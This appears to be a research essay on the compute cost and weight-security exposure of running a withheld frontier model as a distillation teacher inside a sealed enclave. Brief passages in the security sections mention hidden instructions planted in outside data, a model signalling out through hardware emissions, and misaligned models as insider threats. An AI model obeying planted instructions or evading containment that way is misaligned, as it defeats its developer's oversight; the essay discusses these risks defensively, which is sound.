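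The savings can be large in the right conditions. A student of 10 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.2 with about half the computing and half the tokens of ordinary training. A student of 500 million parameters reached 2.4 with about three quarters of the computing and two thirds of the tokens. (The paper assigns these figures to the case that charges for everything, which contradicts its own finding that distillation never saves computing there. It probably meant the case with scoring alone.)

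These savings depend on a teacher that takes little compute to run. If the project has to supply the compute for scoring but not for the teacher's training, the best choice is a small model trained for a very long time, since it gives good probabilities with little compute per token. The example teacher takes much more, and training the student on a token it has scored takes 4.3 times as much compute as training on a plain token. Scoring therefore saves compute only if it cuts the number of tokens the student needs by a factor of more than 4.3, and halving the number isn't nearly enough. The case for scoring every token is stronger if the developer is short of good text, as may happen with a target of 43 trillion high-quality tokens, because distillation did best in these experiments when tokens were limited.

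### How much a better teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's loss $L_T$ on held-out text. A small teacher and a large one with the same loss produced equally good students. They summarised the student's loss $L_S$ in this law:

$$L_S = L_T + G\,R^{\gamma}$$

The two terms $R$ and $G$ are

$$R = A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}$$

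$$G = L_T^{-c_0}\,(1 + x^{1/f_1})^{-c_1 f_1}, \quad \text{where } x = \frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}$$

$\tilde L_S$ is the loss that the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $c_0$, $c_1$, $d_1$ and $f_1$ are constants fitted to the experiments. The term $R$ shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. The term $G$ depends on how good the teacher is compared with the same student trained without a teacher. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

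The law needs $G$ because of the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, the student improves at first but gets worse past a certain point. In a simplified mathematical model, researchers proved that this happens when the teacher learns patterns the student can't represent, at the expense of patterns the student could have copied. They saw the same U-shaped curve in small neural networks, both when they enlarged the teacher and when they trained it on more data.

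Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested these conclusions with 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. On new text from the same source as the training data, the teacher's loss predicted how much the student gained, whatever the teacher's size. It predicted the gain poorly on other kinds of text and on 15 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

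The benchmark results show no clear advantage from using a larger teacher. With teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the student's average score rose by 4.3% when the teacher was the same size as the student, by 3.5% when it had 3.8 billion parameters, and by 2.8% when it had 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on only 30 billion tokens, the score rose by 4.3%. These differences are small and the tests are noisy, so the exact order may not be reliable. Scoring with the 8-billion-parameter teacher takes 1.6 times as much computing as training the student, while scoring with the teacher of equal size takes a third as much as training the student.

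If this carries over to larger models, the sealed teacher is a poor choice for scoring ordinary text. A smaller model with 20 billion active parameters could do this scoring in the running example with $4\times10^{23}$ operations, a tenth as many as the sealed teacher, and it might not need to be in the enclave. I wouldn't extend the argument to tasks that only the strongest model can do, such as writing correct solutions to very hard problems, because neither study tested them. Busbridge and colleagues also caution that their law may not apply to students that train on text the teacher wrote.

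There is less evidence about on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scaling law covers only existing text. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines how teacher and student size affect the transfer of skills, but it measures progress by how far training has moved the student's probabilities, not by how much computing was used. A developer can't yet look up how large a teacher to use for a given computing budget.

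### A dataset for the last stage of training

The sealed teacher is more likely to be worth running in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Datasets for this stage are much smaller. Suppose the teacher supplies 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of the student's 10 trillion. The work falls by the same factor, to $4\times10^{21}$ operations, which takes 46 chip-days for scoring or 140 to 460 for writing.

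One rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 21 terabytes of fast memory, ten times the size of the teacher's weights. The rack could score this dataset in about 15 hours or write it in two to six days. If the developer kept only one answer in four and removed the reasoning that made up three quarters of each, writing the dataset would take the same rack between one and three and a half months.

Storing the teacher's outputs is easy at this scale. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the teacher's most likely tokens for 536,258 reasoning examples took up 116 gigabytes, and reading them from disk cut the time for each training step by 38% compared with running the teacher.

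On-policy distillation of the same size needs only 46 chip-days of scoring, but if the student's training takes three weeks, the teacher has to stay loaded that whole time, even if its chips are mostly idle.

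## What have developers reported about the size of this work?

Developers of openly available models have reported using up to about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for one family of students, as much as the running example assumes. Where the model that wrote the text is known, it was usually a modest one, and the strongest teachers wrote only millions or billions of tokens. The companies with the most capable models publish very little about how they train their own students, so the least is known about the developers most likely to want a sealed teacher.

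### The public record

The largest reported volumes are in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) each describe trillions of synthetic tokens, many of them from rewritten web pages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), by NVIDIA, also describes a very large translation project and two cases in which a larger model supplied probabilities. *It's All Training* (2026) covers small research models trained entirely on synthetic text.

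Most of the other reports concern post-training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4*, *GLM-5* (2026) and independent research notes on a Chinese model, *Kimi K3*, describe on-policy distillation. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using a larger coding model to generate training material for a smaller one. The table runs from the newest report, in November 2026, back to DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, and gives sizes in total parameters.

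| Student | Teacher | Output | Tokens, examples or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 3.7 to 375 billion | – | Synthetic pretraining text | About 10 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120 billion | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | Top 128 probabilities | 1 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | Top 128 probabilities | 1 trillion tokens |
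| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Mainly Gemma 4, 31 billion | Translations into Indian languages | 2.83 trillion tokens |
| Small research models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then small models trained on its output | Synthetic text | 53.6 million tokens from Gemini; 10,804 GPU-hours for the small models |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Nine specialist versions | Scores on the student's text | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | More than ten specialist versions | Scores on the student's text | Up to about 200 million tokens per batch |
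| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Several open models | Written answers | Millions of examples |
| DeepSeek-V4, up to 1.6 trillion | More than ten specialist versions | Full probabilities on the student's text | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | Questions, answers and coding sessions | – |
| Arcee Trinity Large | – | Mostly rewritten web pages | Over 8 trillion tokens |
| GLM-5 | Its own earlier checkpoints | Scores on the student's text | – |
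| Solar Open | Solar Pro 2 and other open models | Synthetic pretraining text | 4.5 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | Rewritten web pages | 2.1 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3-8B (2025), 8 billion | Larger Qwen3 models | Scores on the student's text | 1,800 GPU-hours |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025), 400 billion | Llama 4 Behemoth, nearly 2 trillion | Probabilities | – |
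| Gemma 3 (2025), up to 27 billion | Unnamed | 256 randomly drawn tokens per position | Up to 14 trillion tokens |
| Six models (2025), 1.5 to 70 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | Written answers | 800,000 examples |

### Bulk text from modest models

NVIDIA could rewrite trillions of tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano because the model it used activates only 3 billion parameters per token. The example teacher would have needed about 67 times as much computing to write the same text, and the result might not have been more useful. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of rewriting for pretraining, found that the benefits were similar across families of rewriting models and that a better model did not reliably produce better training text. Like Lu and Liu's results on scoring, this finding suggests leaving ordinary web text to models outside the enclave.

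The developers of K2-Horizon also spent little compute on answers they later discarded. They didn't check most mathematical solutions against reference answers or run the generated code, because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of useful steps. They removed only badly damaged text, such as answers that broke off or got stuck in a loop. In the cost formula, the share of answers kept is therefore close to 1.

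A student may train on far fewer tokens than its teachers generated. NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, but it allotted only 10 billion tokens to Indian-language text in the relevant stage of Super's training. Some of that text was natural, so the student used less than 0.4% of the synthetic text in that stage. NVIDIA is publishing the whole collection for other developers to use, which a company with a sealed teacher would probably avoid doing.

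NVIDIA's figures also allow a check on the speeds assumed for writing. For the twelve main languages, Gemma 4 read 1.36 trillion tokens of English, counting a document once for each language, and wrote 2.27 trillion tokens in the languages' own scripts. After NVIDIA had improved its software, the median cost was 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens. At that rate, the translation takes

$$1.36\times10^{6} \times 0.335 \approx 455{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

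or about 630 chips for 30 days. With 31 billion active parameters, each chip would have done roughly $0.9\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second on the text it wrote. That is slightly below the slow end of the range assumed for the example teacher, which at this speed would need about 18,000 chips to write 10 trillion tokens in a month. The GPU-hours also leave out quality checks and the rewriting of poor translations, so a real data project can run far below benchmark speeds.

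*It's All Training* describes a way to produce a large corpus with very little text from a strong teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27,308 requests, producing 53.6 million tokens. The researchers used these to train small models for separate jobs, such as writing questions or arithmetic exercises, and those models then generated the corpus. The example teacher could write 53.6 million tokens in less than an hour on one rack of 72 chips. But the small models would limit the quality of the corpus, and we can learn little about frontier students from the project because its main comparison used students of 600 million parameters.

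### Probabilities from a larger model

The two distillation runs for Nemotron 3.5 give the sizes of both models and the number of tokens, which is enough to apply the cost formula. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and its student has 12 billion:

$$2 \times (5.5\times10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 1.1\times10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

At $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, this scoring would occupy 42 chips for a month. It takes about 1.5 times as much computing as training the student on those tokens. The scoring for Lightning would occupy nine chips for a month. The example teacher would need about 150 chips to score a trillion tokens in a month.

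These volumes are much smaller than 10 trillion because NVIDIA started from students that had already finished ordinary pretraining. A developer could use a sealed teacher in the same way, training the student on plain text first and bringing in the teacher for the last trillion tokens.

NVIDIA kept the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position and added one entry for the combined probability of all the others. With that entry, the student learns how much total probability the kept tokens should have, which addresses the flaw that Khanbayov and Kurban proved in the common form of top-k. Ordinary training on the real next token supplied 10% of the loss. At four bytes per entry, the stored output for each run would be about half a petabyte.

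Lightning was trained with forward KL, which is consistent with the results of the experiments on existing text. Super used a modified reverse KL, which is more surprising because plain reverse KL did much worse in those experiments. However, the students in those experiments were trained from scratch, while Super was already a capable model.

Google has distilled on more tokens than the running example assumes. According to its 2025 report, it trained all the models in the open Gemma 3 family with distillation, using 2 trillion tokens for the smallest and 14 trillion for the largest. The report doesn't name the teacher. If the teacher had 50 billion active parameters, scoring 14 trillion tokens took $1.4\times10^{24}$ operations, and if it had 500 billion, scoring them took ten times as many. The training sections of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describe pretraining as similar to Gemma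 3's and give neither a teacher nor a token count.

### Written answers and on-policy scores

NVIDIA gives unusually detailed counts of the data that teacher models generated for the post-training of Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated 3.5 million solutions to competitive programming problems. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million solutions to mathematics problems, and one of them also generated most of the roughly 370,000 sessions of computer work in a text terminal. The weights of all these teachers were public, so NVIDIA had no need to protect them.

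The supervised part of post-training used 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens and 19,200 sequences of 515,000 tokens. The total is about 70 billion tokens, seven times the dataset in the running example. The example teacher would need roughly two to six weeks on one rack to write all of it. The true time could be shorter, because the sequences include prompts, documents and the output of software tools, or longer, because NVIDIA discarded many attempts. For programs that run on its chips, NVIDIA generated several candidates per task, discarded those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest.

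Much of the on-policy distillation in the 2026 reports combines or restores skills rather than shrinking a large model. DeepSeek and NVIDIA each trained more than ten specialist versions of a model, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then merged their skills into a single student by having the specialists score its text. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, did the same with nine specialists for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. The developers of GLM-5 used checkpoints from earlier training stages to restore skills that later stages had damaged. In all these cases, the teachers are about as large as the student.

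A company with a sealed teacher would do this kind of merging inside the enclave while building the teacher. Merging adds to the running time and increases the number of sets of weights that need protection, but nothing has to cross the enclave's boundary. DeepSeek's software can handle teachers with trillions of parameters each by keeping their weights in central storage and loading them as needed.

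The scoring itself is a small workload. NVIDIA used 1,024 student answers per batch, each up to 192,000 tokens long, or at most about 200 million tokens per batch. Over 150 batches, the number of steps in the Thinking Machines example, the total would be at most about 30 billion tokens. The example teacher could score them in about two days on one rack, plus extra time for attention, which takes a lot of computing on texts this long. For a smaller case, Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 gives a measured figure of 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation of an 8-billion-parameter student, a tenth of what reinforcement learning took.

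Developers agree less on how much data the teacher should send back. NVIDIA and the developers of GLM-5 used only the teacher's probability for each token the student had written, while DeepSeek compared the models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary. For 30 billion tokens, the teacher would send 60 gigabytes of scores with the first method and about 600 terabytes of hidden states with the second. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that leaving out the probabilities of other tokens may do more harm when a developer merges many specialist models. But NVIDIA merged about as many as DeepSeek using only one score per token, so the smaller output might be enough for a sealed teacher.

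### Teachers withheld from the public

In April 2025, Meta described a case close to the running example. Llama 4 Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and Meta used it to teach Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 17 billion active parameters. Behemoth was still in training at the time, and Meta did not release it.

Scoring all of Maverick's training text in separate passes would have taken 5.6 times as much computing as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this by using the probabilities that Behemoth computed during its own training. It ran extra passes only on text new to the student's training mix. This approach suits a sealed teacher, since the weights have to be loaded for training anyway. The drawback is that some of the probabilities come from a teacher that is only partly trained.

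Anthropic has twice described heavy internal use of models unavailable to the general public. In April 2026, it wrote that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work, while only certain customers had outside access. Its August 2026 risk report described similar use of Mythos 5 and of Model 2, an apparently stronger model that Anthropic has no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory versions.

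These statements establish that a leading developer uses a withheld model to generate data. But "heavily" doesn't give the number of tokens, and the data could be for tests or research as well as for training students. Withholding a model is also much weaker protection than sealing it, because a model that customers can't reach may still run on ordinary company servers.

The claim that Claude Opus 5.5 was distilled from Model 2 is an outsider's guess. Patrick C. Toulme, an engineer at Google, posted on X that a larger teacher had obviously trained Opus 5.5, and that this teacher was probably Model 2. 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong), in *当AI开始“自己教自己”*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, reported that no public evidence confirmed this and that Anthropic's release documents did not describe the training method.

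Toulme pointed to the new model's smaller size and lower cost. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Distillation could explain this, but so could a better design or better training data. Part of the saving comes from the model using fewer tokens for the same task.

### Comparison with public serving

Commercial services process far more text than any of these training projects. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites two company announcements. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, which was therefore about 20 trillion a day. At that rate, Fireworks processes 10 trillion tokens, the total amount of synthetic text in K2-Horizon's training data, in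 about six hours.

These totals probably include input tokens as well as generated ones. If Fireworks processes eight input tokens for every one it generates, as in the SemiAnalysis test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it generates about 4.4 trillion tokens a day. A sealed teacher that generated 10 trillion tokens over a month would produce about 7.5% as much text as Fireworks would in the same time.

The comparison looks less favourable in terms of computing. Most of the large open models on a June 2026 leaderboard in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* have about 30 to 50 billion active parameters, so the example teacher takes four to seven times as much computing per token. If Fireworks mostly runs models of that size, generating the teacher's monthly output would take 30% to 50% as much computing as Fireworks uses to generate text for all its customers in a month. A sealed teacher's demand for chips would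 then be similar to that of a public service. Generating a 70-billion-token post-training dataset would take well under 1% of the computing Fireworks uses in a month.

### How companies divide their computing

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. The final training runs of released models made up only a minority of the research and development spending. The estimate is old and gives no separate figure for data generation, so teacher inference could have been a large or negligible part of the $5 billion.

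*It's All Training* gives a full breakdown, but for a very small project. Of 16,044 GPU-hours, including failed and exploratory runs, 67% went to generating text and 31% to training. The split could be completely different at frontier developers, since they train much larger models and run many experiments that need no synthetic data.

An outsider needs to know a teacher's active parameter count and the number of tokens it processed to work out its workload. NVIDIA has published both for Nemotron 3.5. Google gave the number of tokens for Gemma 3 but did not identify the teacher, and Meta gave the size of Behemoth but not how many tokens it scored for Maverick. Anthropic has published neither figure for Model 2.

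## How does running the teacher expose its weights?

Running a sealed teacher exposes its weights more than storing them in an encrypted file in a vault. While the teacher runs, readable copies of the weights sit in the memory of dozens or thousands of chips, and people have to keep those chips and their software working. Teacher inference exposes the weights much less than public serving or everyday research would, because the developer chooses every input, can leave the software unchanged for a whole job, and loses little by stopping the machines if something looks wrong.

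### Why a running model is easier to steal

In principle, a developer could keep readable weights out of memory with homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. But according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, this was not yet practical at the scale and speed large models need.

A thief needs both the file and the key to steal a stored teacher. RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any way of recovering a lost key, because a recovery system would give thieves another way to get the weights. Once the teacher is running, a thief only has to reach the memory of a working machine, or control a program or person with access to it.

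RAND identified 38 ways attackers could steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts it consulted judged eight of them infeasible for criminal groups and ordinary insiders but feasible for leading states. Keeping the teacher in storage rules out some attacks completely; for example, nobody can exploit a flaw in inference software that isn't running. But storage protects much less against bribery or a break-in, and strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

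### Copies and chips in the running example

A GB300 chip has about 290 GB of memory, so the teacher's 2 TB of weights would just fit on seven of them. The key-value cache also takes up a lot of memory, so the table assumes 16 chips per copy. It shows how many copies the three main jobs need. The last two columns use invented rates, assuming that 5% of chips need a hands-on repair each year and that someone has tampered with one chip in 10,000.

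| Job | Chips and time | Copies | Expected repairs | Chance of at least one altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 10 billion tokens | 72 for 2–6 days | 4 | under 0.1 | 0.7% |
| Score 10 trillion tokens | 1,500 for 30 days | about 100 | 6 | 14% |
| Write 10 trillion tokens | 4,600–15,000 for 30 days | about 300–1,000 | 19–62 | 37–78% |

The number of copies matters less if they are all behind one boundary. A thief needs only one copy, so an attacker who takes control of the whole enclave gains no more from a thousand copies than from four. The outbound limit applies to the enclave as a whole, so extra copies don't let data leave any faster. The developer could spread each copy over a full rack of 72 chips, which would reduce the number needed for scoring from 100 to about 21, but the same 1,500 chips would hold weights.

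The number of chips matters more, because more machines need more repairs, which bring people into the room, and have more components that could be tampered with. But the last column probably overstates the difference between small and large jobs, because a state wouldn't tamper with chips at random. If it altered a whole batch, or the design itself, a facility with one rack could be as badly affected as one with 200. A single altered chip would also hold only a sixteenth of the weights, and the data would still have to get out of the building.

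Copies outside the boundary are a bigger problem than extra copies inside it. RAND warned that one less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave insecure backups as an example. A thousand copies under the same strict rules could be safer than four in the enclave plus one forgotten on a research server. RAND therefore wanted several people, including a senior executive, to approve any full copy of the weights, and wanted no more than 20 people to be able to make one.

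### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights while a machine is using them. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. It also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside. Before the weights arrive, the hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, a step called attestation. Another system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the code is on the approved list.

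With this protection, neither an attacker who has taken over the server's operating system nor a dishonest administrator can read the weights. But the approved program can read them, so a flaw in that program could leak them. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND set three conditions for using it to protect weights. The hardware must resist physical attack, the key must be created inside the protected area and never leave it, and only audited, signed code may run there, and it may output only the model's response.

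Most of a model's computing happens on AI accelerators, which are separate from the server's main processor, so the protection has to cover them as well. In the strongest design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights pass through the main processor encrypted, and only the accelerator can get the key. In weaker designs, the main processor decrypts the weights first, so the developer has to protect and trust that processor too.

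Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial accelerators fall short of SL5. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, the accelerator relies on a trusted environment on the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop, so these chips fail the first of RAND's conditions. Current designs also have no defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to leak data that none would leak alone. Newer chips may close some of these gaps.

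The links between accelerators need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treated the accelerator as a single device and left these links out of their guide. But when a teacher spans 16 chips, the chips must use the links to exchange intermediate results for every token. Thiergart and colleagues want the links to be encrypted and the accelerators to verify one another's identity without relying on the servers they are plugged into.

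They see two promising ways to stop composition attacks. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks the order in which tasks run and does not require the developer to trust the main processor. The other is to allow only a few large, pre-verified blocks of computation, which needs no help from the chip vendor but makes the software harder to write. This second approach looks well suited to teacher inference, which repeats the same computation billions of times, but less suited to research, where people keep wanting to run new computations.

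A developer can't add most of the missing features to chips it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues expect hardware security features to take years to develop, so customers have to ask for them while the vendor is still designing the chip. An enclave built with today's accelerators would have to rely more on its walls, guards and staff.

### Software and outside data

The SL5 rule that only tested and signed code may run in an enclave is hard to follow because inference software draws on many outside packages. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review. A developer would have to do a great deal of work to secure one or build its own.

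Each software change could also introduce a flaw or hide malicious code. For SL3, RAND recommends that production systems install critical security updates within seven days. From SL4 up, it also recommends waiting at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that handles the weights, so that several people have a chance to object. A public service has to follow both rules while customers are using it. Nobody outside can connect to a sealed teacher, so its developer can keep one tested version for the whole job and install updates when the weights are back in storage.

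The amount of software the enclave needs depends on what the teacher is asked to produce. A program that only scores existing text can be fairly small. If the teacher demonstrates computer work, as in the terminal sessions that NVIDIA collected for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it must issue commands and read the results. Thiergart and colleagues would run code written by a protected model in confined environments outside the enclave, so commands and results would cross the enclave boundary at every step.

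A sealed teacher still processes text that outsiders wrote, even though it receives no prompts from the public. This text includes web pages for rewriting and many collections of mathematics or programming problems taken from the internet. RAND's 38 attack routes include prompts that cause a system to run unauthorised code, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside data could carry hidden instructions for the model.

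They propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated filters have checked it, and having people review what the filters flag. They admit that the best available filters are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so screening lowers the risk without removing it.

Screening is much easier for a small job. If the teacher rewrites 10 trillion tokens of web text, or about 7.5 trillion words, and the filter flags one word in 10,000, the reviewers would have 750 million words to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The standard allows them to check a sample instead. For a million prompts of 100 words each, the same filter would flag 10,000 words, which one person could read in 40 minutes.

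### People

The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, whether they steal on their own account or for a state that has bribed, threatened or planted them. They disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a very small number, such as the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. For SL3, RAND settled on at most 50 people with direct access on an isolated network and 100 with access through a channel that limits how much data they can take out.

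Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected zones without an escort, and two of them must always be present. They must escort everyone else, including repair technicians from the chip vendor, and the company must log everything the escorted person does. At least one custodian must help approve any operation on the weights.

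Teacher inference could probably meet even the strictest experts' limit, which is in the low tens of people. Filling two SenL-5 posts around the clock takes nine people working 40 hours a week. The developer also needs engineers to prepare the jobs, but they can write and test the code outside the enclave. A large job would need more staff for repairs and escorts. Research use would be very hard to fit within the limit.

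Nobody knows if a private company can vet these people well enough. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, interviews with references for the most sensitive posts, and repeat screening of SenL-5 holders every 13 months. They call this the best private approximation of a government clearance, but leave open whether SL5 requires the government's help. Monitoring after hiring may matter as much as vetting. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

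### Supply chain and physical access

For SL5, RAND wants the developer to build its own hardware and software or get them from extremely reliable suppliers, such as those the national security community recommends. Frontier developers mostly can't do this for accelerators, because few companies make competitive ones. Thiergart and colleagues accept the limited choice of suppliers and ask for extra checks instead. The developer would test components for counterfeits and tampering, screen key staff at its suppliers, and require those suppliers to hold their subcontractors to the same rules.

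They also want the developer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that security features such as memory isolation work as specified. A sample can show whether the design works, but it is unlikely to catch a single altered chip. If one chip in a delivery of 1,500 has been altered and the developer tests 50, the chance of testing that chip is about 3%. With a smaller job, the developer can closely inspect all 72 chips in a rack.

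The standard's physical protections follow US government rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. The protected zone has interlocking doors at every entrance, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within five if they are accessible outside containers. A running teacher is much closer to the second case, while a drive in a safe fits the first.

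Electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals only while they run, and a capable state can sometimes extract information from them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the building and every rack that processes protected models to be shielded. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. The shielding would also make it harder for an advanced model to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions, which they consider possible. In the running example, scoring 10 trillion tokens would take about 21 shielded racks, and writing them would take 64 to 208.

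RAND adds armed guards, regular inspections of every device, and eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It also wants security to come before availability, so that staff never bend a rule to get a broken system working again. That priority is harder to keep for a public service, whose customers notice every hour offline, than for a sealed teacher, where a three-day stop only delays a dataset.

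### What Anthropic has published about its own protections

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gives an unusually specific account of how a frontier developer protects its weights, describing ten measures. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes would take longer and be easier to spot. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff devices run only approved software. Only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights, and staff log in with hardware security keys, which protect against fake login pages. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic also restricts where anyone can store weights, separates networks by sensitivity, and collects activity logs centrally to look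 for anything unusual.

These measures cover most non-state attackers. Anthropic excludes states with advanced capabilities and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The staff who run a sealed teacher would fit this definition. The company wrote that stopping such attackers would take more security investment than it had made. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave the same measures and exclusions for Claude Mythos Preview.

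*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that the August report, which also disclosed Model 2, still excluded these attackers and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The report also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. One is that Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers with uneven security, a risk that a sealed teacher would avoid by staying in one facility. Another is that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers close other routes to a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder. Sealing the teacher closes those routes almost completely, so it gives a state more reason to steal the weights.

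### Five states of the same model

The table compares five things a developer could do with the example teacher. Scores range from 0 for no exposure to 3 for the most. They are judgements and shouldn't be added up, since a thief needs only one weak point.

| | Readable copies | Duration | Outside inputs | Software changes | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored offline | 0 (none) | 0 (never in memory) | 0 (none) | 0 (none) | 1 (a few key holders) |
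| Teacher inference only | 1–3 (4 to 1,000) | 1 (days to weeks for each dataset) | 1 (screened text, chosen in advance) | 1 (one version for each job) | 1 (a small crew) |
| Research use by staff and agents | 2 (tens to hundreds) | 3 (all year) | 2 (papers, code and data that staff and agents bring in) | 3 (new experiments every week) | 3 (hundreds, most without direct access) |
| Its own further training | 2 (a few large copies and many saved versions) | 2 (weeks to months) | 2 (new training data) | 2 (changes between and during runs) | 2 (training engineers) |
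| Public serving | 3 (hundreds or more, at several sites) | 3 (all year) | 3 (anything a customer sends) | 3 (frequent updates) | 3 (staff at every site, and all customers through an API) |

Teacher inference scores low mainly because it isn't urgent. Customers of a public service expect an answer within seconds, but the developer can generate a dataset in one building at whatever speed the security rules allow. The developer can even accept delays that a commercial service would avoid, such as those caused by making every computation take the same time so that its speed reveals nothing about the weights, as RAND recommends for SL5.

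The low scores depend on how the developer organises the work. A teacher that generates one dataset each quarter in under a week is in memory for at most 24 days a year. On-policy distillation would score worse on duration and outside inputs, because the teacher has to run alongside the student. Generating all 10 trillion tokens would use as many chips as some public services, but the teacher would not serve customers.

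Further training is harder to secure than inference because training software has to save new versions of the weights regularly, and each one needs the same protection as the original. Inference software never needs to write the weights anywhere, so the developer can block every operation that would do so. Outside data is also more dangerous during training, because a successful attack through it changes the model permanently.

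Research use is hard to secure because it is so varied. Some researchers study the weights themselves, and RAND found that popular software for this work gives its users full access to them. Others need only the model's answers, which they can get from outside the enclave. But an AI agent that does research also needs access to code, data and other company systems. Anthropic acknowledged that it sometimes gave Mythos Preview fairly sensitive internal access, and that this raised the risk of exposing sensitive data. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat. A teacher that only answers fixed prompts has far fewer opportunities to do harm.

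### Does research use already expose the weights?

A developer with a model this capable will probably want to use it for research. The weights would then be in memory all year whether or not the model trained any students, so teacher inference might add very little exposure. Suppose the company runs 10,000 research agents and each writes 50 tokens a second around the clock. They would write about 1.3 trillion tokens a month in total, which takes roughly 600 to 2,000 chips at the speeds assumed earlier, or 40 to 120 copies of the teacher. The agents would actually need more chips than this, because they also read a lot of text.

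Those chips could write a post-training dataset of 10 billion tokens in about six hours. A job that size adds almost no exposure if the developer runs it on the same machines under the same rules. The argument doesn't work for the largest job, because writing 10 trillion tokens would keep the same chips busy for nearly eight months. The developer would have to take the chips away from research or build a much larger enclave.

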